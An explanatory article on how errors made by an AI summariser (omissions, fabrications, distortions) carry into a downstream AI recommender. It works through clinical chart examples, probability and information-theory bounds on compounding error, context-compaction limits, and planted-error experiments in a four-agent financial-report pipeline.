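# How Errors Propagate When an AI Summary Feeds an AI Recommendation

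## What a summarise-then-recommend pipeline is and how it can fail

In a summarise-then-recommend pipeline, one AI model, the summariser, shortens a long text, and another, the recommender, bases a recommendation on the summary. The long text, or source, may be a patient's chart, a set of web pages, the working history of a software agent or a shopper's past purchases. The recommendation may be a diagnosis, an answer, an action or an item to buy. The hand-off is the point at which the summary becomes the recommender's input. In the simplest form of the pipeline, the recommender never receives the source, so it can't use the source to tell a mistake in the summary from a true statement.

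### The two stages

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to estimate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next in a passage. It produces an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Apart from what training has stored in its numerical settings, the model can use only its context. This consists of the instructions, documents and earlier conversation that the system feeds in for that answer. Contexts have a maximum length, and long inputs cost more to process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also reports in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that recall gets gradually worse as the context fills up. For these reasons, the pipeline uses a summariser to shorten the material before the recommendation step.

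The summariser receives the source and an instruction to condense it. The model selects and rewrites in one pass, without checking each new sentence against the source unless the designers add that step. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the task will need. They point out that it is also a new text in another voice, and that the change of voice can alter which claims seem settled or important.

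The recommender works the same way, but its instruction is different, such as "propose a treatment", and its input is the summary instead of the source. One model can do both jobs at different times, and some recommenders are ordinary ranking programs that don't use a language model. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts "compressor" and "predictor" and writes the pipeline as X → Z → Y, for source, summary and output. Any information in X that should affect Y must therefore be preserved in Z.

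Some pipelines give the summariser the question before it writes the summary, as in the set-up that He and colleagues use. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) deals with the harder case, in which the system writes the summary before the question arrives. A summariser condensing a patient's chart for general use may omit an allergy that it would be more likely to keep if it were given a question about antibiotics.

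### Where the pattern occurs

Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, offers an assistant that summarises a patient's record before a visit and drafts the visit note from the conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the charting tool can also suggest orders, and TechTarget reports that another Epic product compares the diagnosis and possible treatments with the records of similar patients. A clinician reviews the draft note, but a wrong diagnosis that the clinician misses becomes the starting point of the comparison.

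In **retrieval-augmented generation**, a search step fetches documents that match a question, and a language model answers from those documents instead of from its training alone. If the documents are too long, a summariser condenses them first. He and colleagues give the example of "Deep Research" products, which gather material and write up an answer. The review *Large language models in healthcare* notes that the search may return incomplete, outdated or irrelevant sources, so errors can enter before any summariser starts.

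Anthropic defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The agent issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, so its history grows with every step. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) defines the remedy, compaction, as replacing the history with a shorter text when its length reaches a set fraction of the context limit. Some systems also have sub-agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand tokens to a lead agent.

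**Product recommenders.** A shop's system can condense a long purchase history into a short profile and rank new items against it. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) warn in *The Future is Agentic* that incorrect summaries distort such profiles. If a shopper once bought a pram as a present, the profile may describe them as a new parent, and the system will then recommend nappies.

### Omission, fabrication and distortion

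An invented chart can illustrate all three kinds of error. A 58-year-old woman phones her doctor's surgery after five days of cough and fever. The doctor suspects a chest infection, records moderate breathlessness, mainly on the stairs, and notes that an examination isn't possible by phone. An entry from eleven years earlier records that her throat swelled after a dose of penicillin. A summariser condenses the chart, and the surgery's software passes the summary to a recommender, which suggests what to do next. Given the whole chart, a sensible recommendation would be to see her the same day and, if she needs an antibiotic, to choose one outside the penicillin family.

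An *omission* is a fact needed for the decision that is in the source but not in the summary. Suppose the summary includes the patient's cough, fever, breathlessness and telephone call, but not the old entry about penicillin. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the recommender proposes amoxicillin, a common first choice for chest infections that could kill her because it is a type of penicillin.

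The definition specifies information "that the decision needs" because a summariser is supposed to leave things out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, uses a similar criterion, counting missing information as an omission if the reference text contains it and safe, effective care requires it. If the woman had phoned only to move an appointment, the missing allergy would not have counted. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first discards exact numbers, exceptions to general rules and fine distinctions, and an allergy is an exception to a general rule about treatment.

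A summary can also omit detail throughout. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) describes a composite case of a young woman taking oral contraceptives who has a clot in her lung after a long flight. The generated note is reduced to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." Both statements are correct, but they leave out the flight and the contraceptives. A recommender needs those details to propose how long she should take the anticoagulant, because a clot with a temporary cause usually calls for a shorter course.

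A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. In the invented chart, the summariser might add "chest clear, oxygen level normal". Notes about coughs very often contain such a line, so a language model is likely to produce it. Given a normal examination, the recommender advises rest and fluids at home, and nobody listens to her chest. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, give examinations that never occurred as a standard example of fabrication by AI scribes, the tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. Fair inferences are not fabrications. If the chart records a cough and a fever, a careful reader would not object to "symptoms of an infection".

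A *distortion* keeps a fact from the source but alters its degree, certainty, time or context. If "moderate breathlessness" becomes "severe breathlessness", the recommender sends an ambulance, and the woman spends an unnecessary night in an emergency department. The opposite error would keep someone at home who needed to be in hospital. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, distinguish distortion from fabrication and give an example in which only the context is lost. A doctor writes that a recurrence of cancer is unlikely, but mentions it only because the patient keeps asking. A model may take this as a sign that the doctor is actively considering a recurrence.

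All of these have counterparts in real tools. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found commercial scribes that wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, as well as notes with allergy information missing or wrong. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, report a summary that swapped "moderate" and "severe" in describing a patient's narrowed heart valve. (Their text and their table disagree about which word was the right one.)

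He and colleagues instead classify a summariser's errors by what the recommender receives. The summary may contain a wrong answer, no answer, or an answer missing some necessary details. Fabrication and distortion cause the first kind of error, and omission causes the other two.

### What becomes of an error after the hand-off

A wrong summary does not always lead to a wrong recommendation. The recommender may pass the error on, ignore it, correct it or amplify it.

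An error passes through when it reappears in the recommendation, or changes it, without growing or shrinking much. For example, a summary might leave out a patient's allergy to amoxicillin, and the recommendation might then be to prescribe it.

An ignored error makes no difference to the output. If the recommender only has to choose between a chest X-ray and a follow-up call, the allergy missing from the summary doesn't affect the choice. The error is harmless only because of the question asked, and it would matter if the recommender used the same summary to choose an antibiotic.

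A recommender can correct an error in the summary only if it has other information that reveals the error. If the summary contains both the invented chest examination and the fact that the consultation took place by telephone, the recommender can reject the examination. A separate pharmacy record of the penicillin reaction would let it restore the missing allergy. Some lost information is easier to recover than the rest. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that a coding agent can recover a lost product requirement from files it has already written, but that those files don't help it recover a lost instruction about how it should behave.

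Amplification makes the error bigger. The recommender may infer "probable respiratory failure" from "severe breathlessness", which is graver than anything in the summary. If the software then files that inference in the chart, it becomes part of the source, and the next summariser can repeat it faithfully. Storage also amplifies errors by repetition. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo use the term "memory drift" for a wrong or outdated fact that a recommender retrieves and applies on every request until someone corrects it, as with the shopper and the pram. For agents, *Context Compaction Theory* adds that each compaction works on the output of earlier ones and can only discard more. Compaction errors, in the words of *SemaClaw* (2026), "are silent, they compound", and nobody can recover the lost material once the original history is gone.

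The propagation rate is the share of first-stage errors that reappear in the recommender's output or change it, so it counts both errors that pass through and errors that are amplified. Researchers define these categories differently. Liu and colleagues plant an unconfirmed diagnosis in a record and label it in the downstream text as hardened (now confirmed, so its certainty has been amplified), carried (still only possible, so it has passed through) or absent. "Absent" covers both ignored and corrected errors, because the output alone does not show why a diagnosis is missing. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo define propagation more formally, as a factually incorrect message from one agent that makes a later agent's message incorrect too. Read strictly, their definition excludes the missing penicillin allergy, since the summary that omits it contains no incorrect statement.

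### Why an omission is harder to notice than a contradiction

A contradictory summary contains two statements that cannot both be true, such as "severe breathlessness" and "walked two miles this morning without difficulty". The conflict is reason enough to go back to the chart or ask the patient, even if the summary doesn't show which statement is true.

An omission produces no contradiction. *KVMem* (2026) argues that because compaction loses information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). For example, two women's charts might differ only in the line about penicillin allergy, and the summariser might drop that line. The recommender then receives identical text for both and has no basis for treating them differently, however capable it is. It can ask every patient about allergies before proposing an antibiotic, which is a good rule but protects only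 against gaps that somebody anticipated.

Strictly, the argument also covers distortions and fabrications, because a chart with "moderate" and a chart with "severe" can produce the same summary. But a checker can compare a distorted or fabricated sentence with the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that an omission leaves no text to point at, so a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing definite to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) treats noticing a gap as a separate ability from recalling what is present. It attributes the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another, which has trouble representing something that is not there. The problem is worse when an agent does not know what compaction removed, because, as Woolford and Suzuki observe, it then has little reason to look for it.

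A fixed heading such as "Allergies:" can make missing information easier to notice, because the space after it is left empty. But it can also lead the summariser to write "none known" without evidence, which replaces the omission with a fabrication that nothing else in the summary contradicts.

### Component error and end-to-end error

Component error is the error rate of one stage, measured on its own. End-to-end error is the rate at which the final recommendation is wrong, judged against the source or against what happened to the patient, the user or the task. A developer who measures only the summariser's component error may know very little about the pipeline as a whole.

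Suppose the invented chart contains forty facts. One summary keeps thirty-nine of them and drops the allergy, for a score of 97.5 per cent. Another keeps thirty and drops ten about childhood illnesses, an old ankle sprain and a change of address, scoring 75 per cent. Only the higher-scoring summary leads to a recommendation of amoxicillin. Weighting the facts by importance would fix the ranking here, but importance depends on the decision, and one summary may be used for many decisions that nobody has yet specified.

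Similarly, a good score for the recommender on complete, accurate charts shows how well it reasons from good input, but reveals little about whether it would flag a physical examination recorded for a telephone call. A developer also can't find the pipeline's error rate by adding the error rates of the two stages, because the recommender can go wrong on a perfect summary or reach the right answer from a faulty one. Formulas from probability theory for combining the rates rely on assumptions about how the errors of the two stages are related.

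An evaluator who compares the recommendation only with the summary will approve the amoxicillin, because it is consistent with the summary. To find the mistake, the evaluator has to check the chart. Even after finding a wrong recommendation, the evaluator can't tell from it alone which stage caused the error. He et al. call this the attribution problem. They argue that without a way to judge the summary separately, developers who want to know which model to improve have to rerun the whole system with one combination of models after another.

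## What probability and information theory predict

The error rate of a two-stage pipeline depends on how often the summary is wrong and on what the recommender does with a wrong summary. Let E stand for a summary error that matters to the decision, such as the missing penicillin allergy. Every wrong recommendation follows either a summary with such an error or a summary without one, so

P(wrong) = P(E) · P(wrong | E) + P(not E) · P(wrong | not E)

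The vertical bar means "given", so P(wrong | E) is the recommender's error rate on faulty summaries. The formula holds however the two stages are related, because it only divides the cases into two groups and adds up the failures.

### A worked example with two stages

Suppose 10 per cent of summaries contain an error that matters, and the recommender goes wrong on 40 per cent of those summaries and 5 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 cases, it makes 40 wrong recommendations from the 100 faulty summaries and 45 from the 900 sound ones, for a total of 85, or 8.5 per cent.

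Multiplying the two success rates gives 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, the share of cases in which neither stage makes a mistake. The remaining 14.5 per cent overstates the rate of wrong recommendations, because it includes the 60 cases in which the recommender reaches the right answer from a faulty summary.

A developer can also use the full formula to decide what to improve. In this example, improving the summariser helps least, even though it has the more alarming error rate. Halving that rate brings the total down to 6.75 per cent, whereas halving the recommender's error rate brings it to 6.5 per cent if done for faulty summaries and 6.25 per cent if done for sound ones.

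The gap between 40 and 5 per cent may not come from the summary errors, because a difficult chart can cause errors at both stages. Suppose half the charts are easy and half are hard. The summariser errs on 2 per cent of the easy charts and 18 per cent of the hard ones. The recommender errs on 1 per cent and 9 per cent, whatever the summary contains. Recommendations will then be wrong after 8.2 per cent of faulty summaries and 4.6 per cent of sound ones, even though the summary errors have no effect. To measure their effect, an experimenter has to keep the chart the same and change only the summary.

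### More stages and the pⁿ rule

An agent that compacts its history many times has more than two stages. Let eᵢ be the chance that the text contains an error that matters after stage i. If each stage adds an error to a sound text with probability a, and removes an existing error with probability r, then

eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ · (1 − r) + (1 − eᵢ₋₁) · a

The worked example is one step of this calculation, with eᵢ₋₁ = 10 per cent, r = 60 per cent and a = 5 per cent. If further stages have the same a and r, the error rate settles at a/(a + r), which is 7.7 per cent here. If no stage removes errors (r = 0), the chance of a sound text after n stages is (1 − a)ⁿ, which is the popular pⁿ rule with p = 1 − a. With p = 0.95, 60 per cent of texts are still sound after ten stages and 36 per cent after twenty.

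People often use the rule to argue that language models can't handle long tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. For example, if each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a passage of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 37 per cent of the time. The argument assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Under these assumptions, the longest task that a model completes with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. At 99 per cent accuracy, the success rate falls below one half at 69 steps. Raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9 per cent, increases this to 693 steps, about ten times as many.

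Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the minutes a human would need, rather than by steps. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the next minute of work as in any other. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. Ord applied the model to data from METR, a research organisation that times people on the tasks it gives to AI agents. The model predicts that the task length an agent can manage with 80 per cent success is 0.32 times the length it can manage with 50 per cent success. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

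### Do long tasks follow the rule?

The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, and success rates can decline more slowly when errors are correlated. Suppose that the model never fails on half of all tasks, which are easy, and gets each step right 90 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95 per cent, but it completes 67 per cent of ten-step tasks instead of the 60 per cent given by pⁿ, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks.

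Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion, that success falls faster than the rule predicts because errors are positively correlated. They ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in all, and predicted each model's success rate on long tasks by raising its rate on short tasks to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B falls short of the prediction, with 22 per cent against 33. But eight of the ten models beat it, including DeepSeek V3, with 85 per cent against 74. The average success rate also rises slightly between the long tasks and the very long ones, from 50.5 to 52.1 per cent. The fourth power is a rough guess, since the short tasks take a person up to five minutes and the long ones take between 30 minutes and two hours. A larger power would lower the predictions, and those eight models would beat them by more.

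METR's data also did not fit a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter k equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is below 1 if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

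The hazard can fall across many tasks without falling within each one. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that success curves of the kind Hamilton fitted are compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within every task. Such curves therefore can't show whether a single long task follows pⁿ.

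Zhao tested whether accuracy per step depends on task length by giving models the same calculation at two lengths. Each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another, and the 48-step version begins with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. If every step had a fixed accuracy, models would do equally well on those 24 steps in both versions. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. gpt-oss-20b scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task continued to 96. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. These are small models doing one kind of arithmetic, but the result is clear evidence that the error rate per step is not the same at every task length.

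Error rates can also differ within a single text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk. If a 100-token passage has five key tokens with a 5 per cent error rate, and the rest have an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the whole passage has a 77 per cent chance of being correct. If it grows to 1,000 tokens and still has only five key ones, the chance is 70 per cent. It would be 7 per cent if all 1,000 tokens had the original passage's average error rate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) adopts the exponential formula as a starting hypothesis for mathematical puzzles, but similarly notes that solving one often takes a single correct insight instead of a long derivation without mistakes.

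**Self-correction** makes r greater than zero, so the error rate can level off instead of rising towards 100 per cent. But agents often fail to correct errors even when they have the evidence they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault came a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. These figures don't give a recovery rate, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded.

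**Reliance on earlier mistakes** has the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, kept the total error-free through turn 15 in fewer than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same at every step, it would have been about 95.5 per cent or lower, so accuracy must have fallen after the near-perfect first step.

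To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long, correct histories better, but wrong histories still affected them. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect. Zhao's models also reasoned before answering, but their accuracy still fell on the longer tasks, so reasoning removes only one of the causes.

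Two other studies of repetitive tasks find that accuracy drops suddenly instead of decaying at a steady rate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the results with an error rate per step that grows exponentially with the length of the output. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute wrong answers to small errors in the attention mechanism that build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula, which has two adjustable parameters, closely matches the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many tasks, with some exceptions. The evidence supports pⁿ only as a baseline. A developer can't predict a pipeline's reliability from the accuracy of one step without also knowing how errors cluster, how often later stages fix them and how accuracy changes with length.

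### The data processing inequality

Probability theory leaves open the possibility that a better recommender could repair any summary. Information theory rules this out when the summary is the recommender's only evidence about the case. Let T be the truth (whether penicillin would harm the woman in the invented chart), X the source, Z the summary and Y the recommendation. In the simplest pipeline they form a chain:

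T → X → Z → Y

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item immediately before it. The mutual information I(T; X) is the average amount by which reading X reduces uncertainty about T. He and colleagues have an estimator for the mutual information between a source and its summary. The data processing inequality states that

I(T; X) ≥ I(T; Z) ≥ I(T; Y)

The proof calculates what X and Z together reveal about T in two ways:

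I(T; X, Z) = I(T; X) + I(T; Z | X)

I(T; X, Z) = I(T; Z) + I(T; X | Z)

The term I(T; Z | X) is the information about the truth, T, that the summary would add for someone who already had the source. It is zero because the summariser had no other evidence about the patient. The term I(T; X | Z) is the information about T that the source would add for someone who had only the summary, and it can't be negative. The source therefore contains at least as much information about T as the summary does. The summary contains as much as the source only if the source would add nothing about T for someone who had the summary. Applying the same argument to T, Z and Y gives the second half of the inequality.

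Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to compare one agent that has the full context with several agents that exchange messages. They also argue that the best decision from the full context must be at least as good as the best decision from a message, because an agent with the full context could write the message itself and then apply whatever rule the receiving agent would have used.

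For the two women whose charts, x₁ and x₂, share a summary z, the recommendation can depend only on z and perhaps on chance, so

P(Y | x₁) = P(Y | z) = P(Y | x₂)

Suppose one in ten patients with this summary has a penicillin allergy. Recommending amoxicillin to all of them endangers one in ten, while avoiding penicillins gives the other nine in ten a second-choice drug. A more capable recommender, a vote among several recommenders, and a checker that reads only the summary all face the same choice, because none of them can tell which patients have the allergy. A separate pharmacy record would help because, unlike the recommender's general medical knowledge, it provides information about the particular patient that didn't pass through the summary.

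Experiments can closely reproduce the predicted loss. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) calculates how much worse predictions should become when agents pass on reports instead of the complete facts, and compares this with the measured loss in nine settings. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the two figures differed by at most 0.020 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The differences were larger for a Qwen model a third of that size.

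### Why a shorter text can still help

The data processing inequality compares the best possible use of the source with the best possible use of the summary. A real recommender may overlook or misread things, and it may do so more often in a long text. Its error rate has two parts, one due to missing information and one due to poor reading. Suppose an ideal reader would be wrong in 1 per cent of cases with the full chart and in 4 per cent with the summary. If a real recommender's reading mistakes add 9 percentage points with the chart but only 3 with the summary, its total error rates are 10 and 7 per cent, so it makes better recommendations from the summary even though the summary has lost information.

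*PACE* (2026) identifies two conditions for applying the inequality to the comparison between one agent and several. Both arrangements must have the same total number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent's reasoning must not get worse as its context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) recounts experiments in which Tran and Kiela masked or replaced parts of the context. The single agent lost its advantage once the corruption was heavy.

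In Zhao's arithmetic task, the 24th result is close to a perfect summary of the first half of the calculation, because it is all a model needs to continue. When Zhao supplied the correct 24th result and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 per cent, about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. The experiment can't show whether the shorter lists or the absence of earlier reasoning made the difference. The benefit also depends on someone having verified the 24th result, since an error there would carry through the second half.

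### What a summary must keep when the questions are unknown

A summary written for one known question can be very short. If a chart records forty unrelated yes-or-no facts and the only question is about penicillin, one bit is enough. If the question could be about any of the forty, the summary needs forty bits to guarantee a correct answer. With fewer, at least two different charts would have the same summary, so a question about a fact on which they differ would get the same answer for both, and one of those answers would be wrong.

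*Context Compaction Theory*, by Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, turns this reasoning into a general theorem. It uses communication complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how much two parties must tell each other to solve a problem. In the one-way version, Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without seeing his question. The theorem states that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that keeps Bob's errors below that rate. The proof treats the summariser as Alice and the model that reads the summary as Bob, so any method for one problem also solves the other, with the same length and the same errors.

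Decades of existing results apply to this problem. One example is an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses, and must later say whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since the list could contain any package, the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly. For 500 packages with 40-bit names, this takes at least about 15,500 bits. Writing out the names takes 20,000, so summarising can't save much.

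Accepting occasional errors helps less than one might expect. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set. It never misses a member but sometimes gives a false alarm for a non-member. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would need only about 4,800 bits to record the 500 packages. But if the security list names 100 packages and the project uses none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The pⁿ rule does apply here, because the false alarms of an idealised filter are independent.

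The theorem also covers summaries that keep selected passages word for word, but these may need more space than freely written ones. Suppose a history can contain any combination of 1,024 possible items, each taking 10 bits to write down, and the later question is which items it contained. A freely written summary can use one yes-or-no mark per item, or 1,024 bits in total. A summary that can only copy items from the history needs room for all of them, or 10,240 bits.

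These minimum lengths apply however capable the reader is, but a language model may not be able to write or decode the shortest summary possible in theory. They also describe a single compaction, which is the most favourable case for an agent. A shorter summary may be enough if a designer knows which questions are likely and only the average error matters. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary who reads the summary before choosing the question.

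Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a real system comes to the minimum. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it, with instructions stating that all later questions would ask whether a given address was on the list. The summaries described the kinds of address in the list, such as imitation PayPal pages and genealogy sites, so the model had to guess from how closely an address resembled those descriptions. Its error rates in three trials were 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent, no better than chance. When the full list of about 500,000 tokens was still in its context, the error rate was 2 per cent, so the compaction caused the failure. The summaries contained less than one bit per address. At that length, even an ideal method would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, and a Bloom filter about a third of the time.

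If the recommender can ask for what it needs, the summariser doesn't have to guess future questions. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent had a table of information and another had a question about it. When the sender couldn't see the question and had a limit of 64 tokens, a fixed message led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the receiver could send its question first, all 100 answers were correct. If the sender knew the question from the start, a fixed message of 10 tokens was enough. In a summarise-then-recommend pipeline, asking for more information works only if the system has kept the source and the recommender recognises that it needs to ask.

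## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

In a planted-error experiment, researchers run a pipeline twice on the same case, and the only difference is one known mistake in the second run. For the invented chart, they might change "moderate" to "severe" in the summary. If the recommender sends an ambulance only in the second run, the planted error is the likely cause, because the chart is equally difficult in both.

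The planted error has to matter to the decision, and it has to be the only one. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a screening step that rejects edits failing either test. One rejected edit raises a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85, which wouldn't change the patient's treatment. The suggested replacement changes the potassium level at which the patient needs same-day emergency assessment. Another edit adds a diagnosis of reflux but also changes something unrelated, so nobody could tell which change had an effect.

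The correct answer must also stay correct after the edit. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds misleading findings to 1,050 diagnostic cases and has three language models check that the original evidence still identifies the right diagnosis. Each case has a weak and a strong version of the misleading finding, in the same place and format, so comparing them isolates the effect of its strength.

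Language models choose tokens partly at random, so two runs on identical text can produce different outputs. Experimenters therefore need to run many pairs, or repeat the control run to see how much the output varies without any change to the text. This design measures only what happens once an error exists. Measuring how often summarisers make errors requires an audit, such as the scribe study by Fox and colleagues.

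### A false cost figure in a chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, the Analyst computes changes and ratios, the Writer produces 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks that the prose is internally consistent. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the previous agent's text, so it cannot check the figures against the filings.

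The cases were 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of expert-annotated questions about real filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which is what a company spends directly on the things it sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion, and the false one is $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to compute an 8.3 per cent increase on the previous year. The Writer turns this into "significant cost headwinds" and gives supply chain disruptions as the reason. The Reviewer, with no filing to consult, approves the analysis as well structured. One wrong number has now produced a false trend and an explanation for it. An 8.3 per cent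 increase implies that costs in the previous year were about $65.7 billion, so with the true figure the Analyst would have reported a fall of 4 per cent. (The false cost is only 12.8 per cent too high, less than the 15 per cent minimum for planted errors, so the example is probably an illustration and not one of the 346.)

Two checkers then read every agent's text. One was a gpt-4o model acting as a financial auditor, which had no reference data and flagged whatever looked suspicious. The other was a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones and allowed a 1 per cent difference. The table gives the share of all 346 errors that they detected.

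| Text from | gpt-4o auditor | Program with correct figures | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For both checkers, the biggest drop came at the first hand-off, where the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. Singh and Pawar's explanation is that a checker can compare a raw figure directly with the filing, but has to work backwards from a ratio or a sentence about headwinds to find the number behind it.

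Detection fell partly because later agents left out some of the wrong figures, and a checker can't flag a number that is no longer in the text. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including the omitted ones. Singh and Pawar counted the surviving figures in a second version of the pipeline, which used a different model. Without any checks, the wrong number was still present in 92.2 per cent of cases after the Analyst, 65.9 per cent after the Writer and 60.7 per cent after the Reviewer. The Writer, which had to condense the material, removed about a quarter of the errors without detecting them. The rates from one version can't simply be subtracted from those of the other, but omission probably explains much of the fall in detection.

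A wrong figure can still do damage when a report omits it. The count includes only reports that state the wrong figure, so a report that leaves out the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3 per cent increase would count as free of the error.

The table also limits Singh and Pawar's argument that the pipeline destroys the information needed to verify a claim. The program with the correct figures still caught 67.1 per cent of the errors in the final text, and for 244 of the 346 errors, at least one checker flagged the error at every stage. Most of the planted errors therefore remained detectable to a checker with reference data. The gpt-4o auditor's results are harder to interpret because the paper gives no false-alarm rate for it, and it may have caught many errors simply by flagging many figures.

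When auditing the Researcher's text, Meta's Llama 3 70B found 51.4 per cent of the errors, and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0 per cent. Qwen detected 98 per cent of the false percentages but only 86 per cent of the false dollar amounts. A margin that jumps by ten points looks wrong to anyone who knows the industry, but an auditor has to look up a cost figure that is within the normal range for a large company. Singh and Pawar tested Qwen only on the first stage, but they estimate from gpt-4o's decline that it would detect 60 to 65 per cent of the errors in the final text.

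### Checks at every hand-off

The last experiment ran the pipeline in three versions, all using Google's gemini-2.5-flash model. The first had no checks. The second had an end check, in which a program compared the finished report with the correct figures. The third had a gate at each of the three hand-offs, where the same program checked the text and attached corrections for the next agent.

The wrong figure survived in 60.7 per cent of cases with no check, 58.4 per cent with the end check and 16.2 per cent with the gates. Of 140 reports, 26 were free of planted errors with no check, compared with 96 with the gates. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method.

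But the end check couldn't correct anything, because it ran after the last agent and no later step used its findings. The gap between 60.7 and 58.4 per cent is therefore only chance variation between two runs of the same procedure. The comparison shows that gates that can correct errors are better than a check that can't, but not that early correction is better than late correction, which no version of the pipeline tried. A fairer test would send the flagged report back to the Writer with the right figures.

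Early correction probably has an advantage. Replacing $71.2 billion in the Researcher's text fixes the error before anything depends on it, whereas an editor who replaces it in the final report must also find the 8.3 per cent, the headwinds and the supply chain explanation. No one has measured how large that advantage is.

The gates also seemed to make the reports less internally consistent. On a scale from 1 to 5, internal consistency was rated 4.16 with no check, 4.44 with the end check and 3.93 with the gates. Singh and Pawar treat the drop from 4.44 to 3.93 as a trade-off for accuracy. But the end check left the reports unchanged, so the 0.28-point difference between the two ungated versions must be chance variation, and the gated reports scored only 0.23 points below those with no check. The evaluator also couldn't reward accuracy, because it had no access to the correct figures.

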